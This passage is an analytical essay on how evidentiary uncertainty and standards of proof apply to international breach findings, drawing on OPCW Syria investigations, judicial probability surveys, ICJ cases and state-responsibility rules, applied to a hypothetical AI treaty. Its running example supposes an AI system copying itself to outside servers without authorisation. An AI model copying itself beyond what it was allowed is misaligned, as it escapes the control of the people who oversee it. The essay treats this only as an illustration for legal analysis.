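Russia attacked the findings at the weak end of the scale. In September 2016 Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior foreign ministry official, told TASS that the investigators had found no "incontestable evidence" against the Syrian government and that there were therefore no grounds for sanctions. He also said that they had relied entirely on witnesses from the armed opposition or its sympathisers. The mechanism had never claimed that its evidence was incontestable, but a scale with "overwhelming" at the top made it easy to portray "sufficient"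 as a poor result.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) used a stronger term, stating that the mechanism's leaders were "confident" that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun. "Confident" was not one of their three grades. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?*, a former UN inspector still objected that the investigators had left out contradictory interviews and relied on videos whose metadata someone could have altered. Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal, and it closed at the end of 2017.

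The OPCW's member states responded in June 2018 by giving the organisation its own team to identify perpetrators, over the objections of Syria and its allies. The Investigation and Identification Team asks only whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone carried out an attack, and doesn't grade its evidence. Many UN fact-finding commissions use the same standard. In its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team applied this standard to three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and attributed all of them to the Syrian air force. According to Al-Bab (2020), Syria had several chances to present its case but did not respond.

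With a single threshold there is no lower grade for critics to quote, so Syria and Russia put more effort into attacking the investigators. Russia maintained that the OPCW had no right to assign blame at all. The separate fact-finding mission had used similar wording about an attack on Douma, and Syria's UN ambassador had already accused it of "deliberate manipulation of evidence" (United Nations (2020)). But a single threshold doesn't show readers whether a case barely passed or passed easily, which the investigators may know and a government deciding on sanctions would want to know.

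The team repeats in its fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, that its job is to establish the facts and that it can't make final findings of non-compliance. In April 2021, after the team's first report, the OPCW's member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The investigators had published the threshold they used for the facts, but the member states, like the IAEA's Board in 2011, never said how strong the evidence had to be for them to act.

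## Legal standards of proof expressed as probabilities

Governments voted on the Syrian cases without a rule for how strong the evidence had to be. Courts have such rules but express them in phrases rather than numbers. To compare a finding such as "It is likely (65%) that the developer breached the treaty" with a legal standard, a treaty body has to know what probabilities judges attach to those phrases.

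### The four main standards

- **Reasonable grounds to believe** is usually enough to begin something, such as an arrest or a search. American courts call a similar standard "probable cause". UN fact-finders also use "reasonable grounds".
- **Balance of probabilities**, or "preponderance of the evidence" in the United States, is the usual standard in civil cases. The claim must be more likely true than false.
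- **Clear and convincing evidence** is an intermediate American standard for weighty civil decisions, such as ending someone's parental rights.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt** is the standard for a criminal conviction. Judges in Washington, D.C. tell jurors to acquit unless they are "firmly convinced" of guilt, but not to demand mathematical certainty.

The same allegation can meet one standard of proof and fail another. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and the victims' families later won a civil case over the same killings.

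The names of legal standards can mislead. An American police officer can have "probable cause" for a belief that is no more likely to be true than false, which the District of Columbia's appeal court has admitted is "somewhat perplexing".

### What numbers judges and jurors give

For *Burdens of Proof* (1982), McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge in the United States in 1981, asking what percentage of certainty each standard requires, and 195 judges completed it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) repeated the survey with 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who attended training conferences between 2007 and 2012. It also reported the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied.

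| Standard | Average, 1981 | Average, 2007–2012 | Standard deviation, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause to believe | 41% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 17 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 11 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7 points |

The averages barely changed in about thirty years, except for probable cause. Judges also agreed fairly well on the three standards that decide trials. Their answers varied less than readers' estimates for "likely", which had a standard deviation of 13 points in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues.

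The judges agreed much less about the lower standards. In the 1981 survey, the phrase closest to the "reasonable grounds" standard used by UN investigators is "reasonable cause to believe", and answers for it ranged from 10% to 100%. Of 166 judges, 96 put it at 40% or lower and 30 put it above 50%. The US Supreme Court treats it as equivalent to probable cause, but the judges gave it a lower number than probable cause. If a treaty allowed sanctions on "reasonable grounds", the outcome would therefore depend heavily on who was deciding.

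Some answers are hard to reconcile with the wording of the standards. Ten of the 174 judges who rated "more probable than not" put it below 50%. Twenty-one put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 100%, which would make convictions almost impossible if they applied it literally. In a 1978 poll of ten federal judges in New York, one rated an intermediate standard higher (90%) than the criminal standard (85%).

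Jurors seem to separate the standards less than judges do. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, questioned judges, students and 69 Illinois jurors. On a ten-point scale, judges averaged 8.9 for the criminal standard and 6.1 for the civil one, while jurors averaged 7.9 and 7.3. In a 1996 experiment, 480 adults eligible for jury service put the criminal standard at only 61% on average, so a typical participant might have convicted the developer in the invented self-copying case.

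Stating the standard of proof as a probability seems to help jurors apply it. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of experiments on this question, found that when instructions did this, verdicts for plaintiffs became rarer as the standard rose. Purely verbal definitions did not have that effect.

Most judges still dislike expressing standards of proof as probabilities. Several told McCauliff that proof is a matter of quality rather than quantity, and another objection was that judges don't think in percentages. The dispute came up in a 2004 case, in which the District of Columbia's appeal court overturned a finding that a juvenile had committed a robbery. The only evidence came from the victim, who had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and the majority cited Simon and Mahan's survey to show that judges require more. The dissenting judge called the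 attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority's comparison was shaky, since a witness who feels 80% certain may be right much more or much less than 80% of the time.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has never put a number on its standard of proof. Its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), concerned mines that had killed more than forty British sailors in Albanian waters. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The Court rejected this because such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". It still held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines. Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, so the Court let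 it rely on indirect evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because it was alleging the breach of a treaty, the Genocide Convention. The Court refused and required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, both that genocide had happened and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its obligation to prevent it (Palassis, 2017).

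In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that this standard and the rule that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence together made findings of genocide rare by design. Six months later, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. It was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026).

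According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the Court reached this result while reaffirming its "fully conclusive" standard and repeating that the certainty required depends on the seriousness of the allegation. The judges split 9 to 6, mainly over the proof of intent. Klamberg writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) that they agreed on the test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. Agreeing on a numerical standard would not have settled that disagreement, though it might have shown how far apart the judges were.

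The Court also considered how much weight to give other investigators' findings. It thought one UN mission's methods were rigorous but used its findings with some caution, because the mission had applied the lower standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". It gave considerable weight to reports from a second UN body, which had collected evidence with the criminal standard in mind. An AI treaty body should expect courts to treat its findings similarly, and a court would learn more from a stated probability than from the name of either standard.

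The Court hasn't explained why it avoids numbers. EJIL: Talk! says that in earlier genocide cases the Court avoided even the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" because they belong to criminal trials, although its own standard was indistinguishable in practice. The Court probably has other reasons too. Its judges come from different legal traditions, and in many of them the question is whether the judge is personally convinced, which is hard to state as a percentage. A fixed number would also make it harder to demand more certainty for graver charges. And wording such as "fully conclusive" lets fifteen judges sign a judgment without settling whether they mean the same thing by it. That makes agreement easier, but it also makes it harder for a government to tell whether its evidence is good enough to bring a case.

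### Strong elements and a weaker whole

Suppose the AI treaty requires clear and convincing evidence, and its tribunal takes this to mean a probability of at least 0.75. In the self-copying case, the copying (0.95), the attribution (0.85) and the lack of authorisation (0.80) each meet that threshold, but the probability that all three hold is about 0.65, which falls below it. The tribunal would therefore rule against the developer if it applied the threshold to each element separately, but not if it applied it to the accusation as a whole.

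In 1977, the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised the conjunction problem as an objection to treating legal proof as probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a simple version in which a plaintiff proves two independent claims, each with a probability of 0.7. Each claim meets the civil standard, but the probability that both are true is 0.49, which does not. Common-law courts arguably hold that a plaintiff who has proved each claim has proved them together.

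The doubt disappears because courts treat a proven fact as certain. In a 2008 English case, Lord Hoffmann described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". Once a tribunal finds that the system copied itself, it treats the probability of 0.95 as 1 and ignores the remaining doubt. With more elements or less probable ones, the error can be large. If each of the three elements had a probability of 0.75, the tribunal would find a breach even though the probability of a breach was only 0.42.

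English judges have disagreed about using probability in fact-finding. The Court of Appeal criticised it in a 2018 family case. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) replied that the laws of probability help courts avoid contradictory findings, though they don't claim that good fact-finding requires a full probabilistic calculation.

One answer to the conjunction problem is to apply the standard only to the whole accusation, in light of all the evidence. Both defenders and opponents of probabilistic proof have proposed versions of this. The tribunal would then clear the developer at 0.65 but find a breach if the staff interviews raised the total to 0.77. However, this approach makes longer definitions harder to enforce. A fourth element with a probability of 0.75 would reduce 0.65 to 0.48, which is too low even for the balance of probabilities.

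Edward Cheng's answer, intended for civil cases, is to compare the accusation with each specific alternative separately, not with all of them combined. In the self-copying case, the main alternative, with a probability of 0.16, is that the developer's system copied itself with authorisation. The breach is four times as probable, so the accuser would win easily. The logician Rafal Urbaniak objects that this splits up the defence's case. The developer doesn't have to show which innocent explanation is true. In the example with three elements at 0.75, Cheng's method would favour the accuser even though the innocent explanations add up to 0.58.

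The statistician Philip Dawid recommends measuring how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. He uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two independent claims each start at a probability of 0.5, and each has a separate witness who is four times as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. The reports raise the probability of each claim to 0.8, and the probability that both are true from 0.25 to 0.64. The likelihood ratio for the pair is about 5.3, compared with 4 for each claim, so the evidence supports the pair more strongly even though the pair is less probable than either claim alone. Urbaniak has shown that in other cases the combined ratio can be lower than the separate ones. A likelihood ratio also leaves out the starting probability, which a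 tribunal needs to work out how likely it is that the developer it is about to punish is innocent.

Cohen concluded that courts don't use ordinary probability at all. On his account, a conjunction is as well supported as its weakest part, which here would be the lack of authorisation. This matches how courts talk, but there is still a one in three chance that the developer is innocent. For breach findings, it seems best to apply the standard to the whole accusation and publish the elements alongside it, because any sanction will be for the whole breach.

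### The gatecrasher

Cohen also argued that a probability above the threshold may not be enough. In his example, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. They sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that this person didn't pay is 0.501, which is more than half, but few people think the organisers should win. If this evidence were enough, they could sue all thousand spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

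Raising the threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. In an example by Charles Nesson, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. The probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.99, well above what most judges require for a conviction, but convicting one on that basis alone seems wrong.

Those who defend probabilistic proof have several replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews:

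- **The evidence is suspiciously thin.** David Kaye argues that a court should lower the probability when a plaintiff offers nothing but a statistic. This works if the plaintiff could have found more, but in the rodeo and the prison yard there is nothing more to find.
- **The choice of group is arbitrary.** The spectator also belongs to other groups, such as people who have never trespassed, and each would give a different probability. Critics answer that the same is true of all evidence, including eyewitnesses, whom one could group by how nervous they seem.
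- **Such verdicts don't encourage people to obey the law.** Christian Dahlman points out that a spectator who pays is as likely to lose in court as one who doesn't.
- **The intuition is a bias.** Eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and courts might make fewer mistakes if they trusted statistics more.

The last reply has some force, since a court that rejects a 99% statistic but convicts on a much less reliable witness will convict more innocent people. But Dahlman's point matters more for a treaty. If a tribunal could rule against a developer because most companies like it had broken the rule, the developer would gain nothing by obeying the rule. The gatecrasher case shows that a tribunal needs to know where a probability came from as well as how high it is, but not that probability is the wrong measure of doubt.

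### Adding a minimum confidence level

A treaty could require a minimum confidence level as well as a minimum probability. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007) similarly distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which likelihood expresses, from its weight. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that evidence must be reasonably complete before a court rules against anyone.

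Such a rule would help in only one of the two earlier cases at 65%. In the employee case, a 65% likelihood alone would satisfy the balance of probabilities, but the rule would prevent a ruling of breach because confidence is low.

The rule would not stop the rodeo organisers, because their figure of 0.501 comes from a complete and undisputed count, so confidence in it is as high as possible. The log case has the same weakness, because the investigators have high confidence in a figure based entirely on other transfers.

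A treaty would therefore need a separate requirement that at least some of the evidence distinguishing a breach from an innocent explanation concern the event itself. In the log case, door records showing that the administrator was out of the building would meet this requirement. However, some real breaches would leave no such evidence and, like the 99 guilty prisoners, would go unpunished. The treaty body could still publish the 65% as a graded finding and order the developer to keep better records.

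### Likelihood terms and legal thresholds

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false finding of breach does nine times as much harm as a missed breach, the threshold is 0.9, and if the two are equally harmful, it is 0.5.

The table below uses the averages from the 1981 survey of American judges as approximate thresholds, except for the balance of probabilities, which by definition is anything above 50%. The threshold for reasonable grounds is the least reliable because the judges' answers varied so much. "Fully conclusive" evidence would belong in the last column if EJIL: Talk! is right that it matches the criminal standard in practice.

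On the US directive's scale, four of the seven terms cover probabilities on both sides of a legal threshold. A tribunal told only that a breach was "likely" could not tell whether the evidence was clear and convincing, because "likely" includes both 65% and 77%, and only 77% meets that standard. The IPCC's "likely" is worse for this purpose because its range includes two thresholds. A body that sends graded findings to a tribunal should either state the probability as a number or set the boundaries of its terms to match the tribunal's standard.

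| Likelihood term | Reasonable grounds (about 41%) | Balance of probabilities (above 50%) | Clear and convincing (about 75%) | Beyond reasonable doubt (about 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: almost certain (95–99%) | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| US: very likely (80–95%) | Meets | Meets | Meets | **Straddles** |
| US: likely (55–80%) | Meets | Meets | **Straddles** | Fails |
| US: roughly even chance (45–55%) | Meets | **Straddles** | Fails | Fails |
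| US: unlikely (20–45%) | **Straddles** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| US: very unlikely or almost no chance (1–20%) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| IPCC: very likely (90–100%) | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| IPCC: likely (66–100%) | Meets | Meets | **Straddles** | **Straddles** |
| IPCC: about as likely as not (33–66%) | **Straddles** | **Straddles** | Fails | Fails |

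## Why the law of state responsibility requires a yes or no

When the accused is a state, the decision has to be a yes or a no mainly because of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A standard of proof doesn't explain this requirement. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. They cover breaches of every kind of international obligation, so they would apply to an AI treaty except where that treaty had special rules.

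### Attribution, breach and the duties that follow

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 12 defines a breach as conduct "not in conformity with what is required" by the obligation. A few circumstances, such as the other state's consent or an irresistible outside force, can still excuse the conduct.

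A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is still going on, offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology.

The articles do not reduce these duties when a breach is partial. According to the Commission's commentary, a breach can exist even if the conduct is only partly contrary to the obligation. A government that had promised to report every large training run but reported only nine out of ten would be in breach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training a model. A run 1% over that limit would breach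 the treaty, as would a run ten times over it.

The seriousness of a breach affects its legal consequences, but only after somebody has found that a breach occurred. Reparation then depends on the injury, and the Commission attaches extra consequences to gross or systematic violations of the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on genocide.

### The argument that a breach is binary

The case for a binary verdict can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

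1. The legal consequences of a breach attach only to a wrongful act.
2. An act is either wrongful or it isn't.
3. So whoever applies the consequences must decide whether the act was wrongful.

The duties in the 2001 articles arise only from a wrongful act, but states and courts can do a good deal without establishing that one occurred. The International Court of Justice can order binding provisional measures if the claimant's rights are at least plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In January 2020 it ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, though it had not yet ruled on the charge of genocide. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions if it finds a threat to peace, without deciding whether anyone broke a rule.

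The claim that an act is either wrongful or not is convincing when the rule is precise. The invented developer's system, for example, either copied itself without authorisation or didn't. The claim is less convincing for a ban on systems that "unduly" increase their influence, because some cases may have no right answer until a tribunal supplies one. That is a reason for the tribunal to decide whether the increase was undue, but hardly a reason to express its answer as a percentage.

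The conclusion follows, but only for whoever imposes the consequences, and they can decide that something happened without being certain that it did. A tribunal can order a state to pay while admitting that it might be wrong.

A state either breached a prohibition or didn't, but a finding can still express how likely the breach is. Similarly, a patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but a radiologist can report a 65% chance of one, and the surgeon must then decide whether to operate. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility define breach without reference to what investigators believe, and the commentary states that the articles don't deal with evidence or the burden of proof. The articles therefore don't prevent a fact-finding body from reporting a 65% likelihood of breach.

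The same division of labour applies to verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, and leaves enforcement aside. Because confidence comes in degrees, inspectors can report how confident they are.

According to the commentary, the claimant normally has to establish responsibility, but a state that relies on an excuse has to prove it. In the self-copying case, the lack of authorisation is an element of the breach, so the accuser must prove it along with the other elements, and the combined probability is 0.65. If the treaty banned all self-copying and made authorisation an excuse, the accuser would need to prove only the copying and the attribution, which together have a probability of about 0.81. This change in drafting would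 make a finding against the developer much more likely on the same evidence.

### Countermeasures taken on a mistaken belief

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to make another state comply with its obligations. For example, a government might stop supplying AI chips it had promised under a trade agreement until the other state shut down a banned system. Under Article 22, such an act is not wrongful if it stays within the limits in Articles 49 to 54. It must be proportionate to the injury and can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must end the countermeasure once the other state has complied.

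Article 49 permits countermeasures only against a state that is actually responsible for a wrongful act. The commentary says that a state acting on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may be responsible for wrongful conduct if the assessment was incorrect. Good faith is no defence. A government that takes countermeasures when no breach occurred acts unlawfully, even if it was 95% sure of one. If a breach did occur, the countermeasures are lawful even if the government was only 40% sure, provided it kept to the other limits.

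A government can't solve this problem by scaling down its response. If it suspended only 65% of the chip shipments because the breach was 65% likely, there would still be a 35% chance that the whole suspension was unlawful. A smaller suspension would only reduce what the government owed if there had been no breach.

Suppose the self-copying treaty makes each state answerable for its developers, and a government reads that a breach is "likely (65%)". Its options differ greatly in how much they depend on the truth of the accusation:

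| Response | Requires an actual breach? | Position if there was no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an inspection that the treaty allows | No | The inspection may clear the accused |
| End voluntary research cooperation | No | Unfair, perhaps, but lawful |
| Ask a court for provisional measures | No | The order lapses when the case fails |
| Suspend a treaty obligation as a countermeasure | Yes | The suspending state committed a wrongful act |

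Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts, such as ending voluntary cooperation, retorsion. Britain's expulsion of 23 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning was also retorsion, because a state may expel diplomats at any time without giving reasons. Lavrov's complaint that the sentence came before the verdict had political force, but the expulsions did not legally require a verdict.

Governments have announced probable breaches before. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet nuclear tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. He also reported that a radar station near Krasnoyarsk was "almost certainly" a violation of the treaty limiting missile defences. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the yields of the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, and in 1989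 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar was a violation. The accusation made with more confidence was therefore correct, while the other was probably false, which is roughly how graded terms should work. But if the United States had responded to the "likely violation" by exceeding the test limit itself, it would have been relying on the accusation that was probably false.

It is less clear whether states that haven't been injured may take countermeasures. The Commission couldn't agree, and Article 54 leaves the question open. If an AI system copied itself to a server in one country, that country could claim to be injured, but a distant treaty member would have more difficulty. *Third-party countermeasures* identifies the risk of abuse as perhaps the most common criticism, because states judge for themselves and this tends to favour the powerful. Its early example is the British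 naval blockade of the Greek port of Piraeus in 1850. A published probability from an independent body would make it harder for a powerful accuser to exaggerate its case, though it wouldn't give anyone a right to act.

A treaty can replace the general rules with its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set up a separate regime of "Protective Actions", subject to review, alongside ordinary countermeasures. Another treaty could protect a government that suspended an obligation after an independent body had found the probability of a breach to be above a stated level, even if the accusation later proved false. A wrongly accused state would then bear some of the harm, so it would be fair to protect only measures that are easy to reverse.

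### Private developers and their governments

In the invented case, attribution meant connecting an AI system to a developer. Under the 2001 articles it means connecting conduct to a state, and most leading AI developers are private companies, whose conduct is generally not attributable to any state. The main exceptions are:

- **Public powers.** The law has authorised the company to exercise governmental authority, for instance in border control, and it was doing so at the time (Article 5).
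- **Instructions or control.** The company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- **Adoption.** The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

If a defence ministry ordered a company to build a self-copying system, the state would be responsible for the result. It would not be responsible for the same company's commercial work, and according to the commentary, state ownership of the company is not enough to change that. A laboratory that is part of the government is an organ of the state, so its conduct is attributable to the state even if its staff disobeyed orders.

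A state can become responsible for acts that were not its own at first, as Iran did after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice held that the militants weren't acting for Iran when they attacked, though Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Their acts became acts of the state once Iran's leaders had approved the occupation and decided to continue it. By the same reasoning, a government that only defended its developer in public would probably not have adopted the breach, but one that ordered the developer to keep the illegal copies running might have.

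The accuser must also prove that the breach is attributable to the state. Suppose investigators think that, if the developer committed a breach, there is a 10% chance its government instructed it to do so. The probability that the government is responsible for the copying itself is about 6% (0.646 × 0.10), so a headline saying the developer's country "likely" broke the treaty would be badly wrong.

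Treaty drafters can avoid this by giving the state its own duty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each party agrees not to carry out training runs above the limit and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The accuser wouldn't have to show that the government ordered the run. But it's unclear whether a government "permits" a run that a company has hidden from it. The draft also requires a party that discovers such a run to report and halt it, which suggests that an undiscovered run might not put the government in breach. A better text would settle the point, because the two readings could lead to opposite findings on the same facts.

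### Due diligence and risks known in advance

International law often requires states to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent harm by people and companies under their control. A state can meet this duty even if the harm occurs. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that private conduct isn't attributable to the state, but that a state can commit its own wrong by failing to regulate that conduct with due diligence, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. A passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) gives the example of a state that fails to pass the laws needed to limit private emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, the diligence a state owes varies with its responsibilities and capabilities, according to the American Society of International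 Law (ASIL) comment on the opinion. A country with several leading AI developers could similarly owe more than a country with none.

Probability matters to due diligence before any breach has occurred. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, the Court held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A warning that a developer's system has a 30% chance of copying itself could similarly have legal effect. The government could no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and reasonable effort might now require an inspection. A yes-or-no finding would be useless at this stage because there is no breach to assess.

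Whether the government then did enough is still a yes-or-no question, but it can be much easier to answer than whether the copying happened. Whether the copying must also be proved again depends on how the duty is worded. The Court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. If an AI treaty required states to prevent self-copying, and investigators were 90% sure that a government had been careless, they would have to multiply 0.90 by the 0.65 probability that the copying happened, which gives a 0.585 probability of breach. If the treaty instead required states to license and inspect developers, the government's carelessness would be a breach by itself, with a probability of 0.90.

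It is uncertain whether states already have a duty to regulate AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life and the precautionary principle together oblige states to regulate AI's threat to human survival, even though nobody knows how probable it is. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours, and much of its legal history comes from environmental protection. An accusation based on an explicit duty to regulate would be much harder to dismiss.

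### Compensation for a lost chance

Courts sometimes award damages in proportion to a probability, but this is not graded responsibility, because they must first decide yes or no whether there was a breach. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, allow compensation for a lost chance "in proportion to the probability of its occurrence". A company wrongly excluded from a competition that it had a 30% chance of winning could recover about 30% of the prize. The tribunal would use that percentage to calculate the loss only after finding that the company was wrongly excluded.

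An English case from 1987, *Hotson v East Berkshire*, shows how courts limit the idea when the question is one of past fact, as it is with a suspected AI breach. A boy injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have had a 25% chance of preventing permanent disability, and awarded a quarter of the damages for it. The House of Lords overturned that award. It treated the condition of the hip when the boy reached the hospital as a past fact, to be decided on the balance of probabilities. The injury was probably already beyond help by then, so he got nothing for the disability.

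The International Court of Justice has been similarly strict about causation. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but awarded Bosnia no money, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings. The court could have put a value on the lost chance of preventing them, but it didn't. It has been more flexible about amounts. After finding Uganda responsible in 2005 for wartime damage in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it ordered Uganda in 2022 to pay $325 million, using lump sums because the evidence didn't allow exact figures.

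The climate opinion raised another question of degree, because many states contribute to the same harm. The Court thought science could quantify each state's contribution to global emissions. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Judge Georg Nolte responded in a separate declaration that science can't determine the extent of wrongfulness. A state that emitted 10% of the greenhouse gases might owe a share of the compensation, but the 10% measures its share of emissions, not the probability that it broke the law.

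A treaty could go further than any of these examples and make an accused developer pay in proportion to the probability of a breach. The table covers a hundred separate accusations, each involving $100 million of damage and each 65% likely to be true. It assumes the probabilities are well calibrated, so 65 of the developers are guilty.

| Rule | Total paid | Paid by the innocent | Unpaid by the guilty |
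|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full if a breach is more likely than not | $10 billion | $3.5 billion | None |
| Pay 65% of the damage | $6.5 billion | $2.275 billion | $2.275 billion |

The proportional rule collects exactly what the guilty developers owe in total, and the innocent ones pay less than under the verdict. But it misallocates $4.55 billion, counting both what innocent developers pay and what guilty ones avoid paying, compared with $3.5 billion under the verdict. It would also make every developer pay something whenever investigators had any suspicion. And it works only for money, because shutting down an illegal copy or apologizing can't be scaled to a 65% likelihood.

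Drafters who mainly want to compensate victims can require payment without a finding of breach. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million without admitting liability. A claim under a similar rule in an AI treaty would still require proof of whose system caused the damage, but it need not require proof of authorisation, the weakest element in the self-copying case.

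## How AI safety reports and incident investigations state uncertainty

A tribunal that must answer yes or no needs someone to establish the facts first. No international body does this for AI yet, but scientific panels already assess AI risks in general, and researchers have begun to investigate particular incidents. Both groups mostly express doubt in ordinary prose, so readers have to judge the level of confidence from the wording of each sentence.

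### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

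The UK government notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the report's drafting procedures. The report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and it can note dissenting views if efforts to reach consensus fail. Writers can therefore record a disagreement instead of looking for vaguer wording that everyone accepts.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities improve quickly but evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Investigators of a suspected breach face a somewhat different problem, because the event is in the past and much of the evidence may already exist. Waiting can still do harm if the developer might delete its logs or illegal copies might still be running.

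The 2026 edition dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high. It also uses new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. A scenario describes one way events could go and needs no probability. Forecasts that include a probability are more useful for calibration because researchers can later score them against what happened.

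The report sometimes separates whether something happens from how often it happens. For example, it says that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". Breach investigators could do the same, since they might be sure that a system copied itself once but not know whether it did so again.

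The report does not define likelihood terms in its pages on scope and process, or print probabilities beside the hedges in its list of key developments. The table gives four of its hedged findings and the probabilities a reader could reasonably attach to them.

| Finding | Probability a reader could take from it |
|---|---|
| AI adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%" | 55–80% on the US directive's scale, at least 66% on the IPCC's |
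| It is "plausible" that AI progress by 2030 could slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically | About 5–90% for each outcome |
| Tests "could not rule out" that new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons | Anything above zero |
| Dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment" | Anything above zero |

The range for "plausible" assumes the reader takes the word to mean at least 5%. The three outcomes cover nearly every possibility, so their probabilities add up to about 100%, and if two of them are at 5%, the third could be as high as 90%. One reader could expect a slowdown and another a dramatic acceleration, and both would have read the sentence correctly. That ambiguity is acceptable in a warning to prepare for several futures. But if investigators wrote that it was "plausible" that the developer's system copied itself, that another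 company's system did, or that a person moved the files, a tribunal would learn almost nothing about which had happened.

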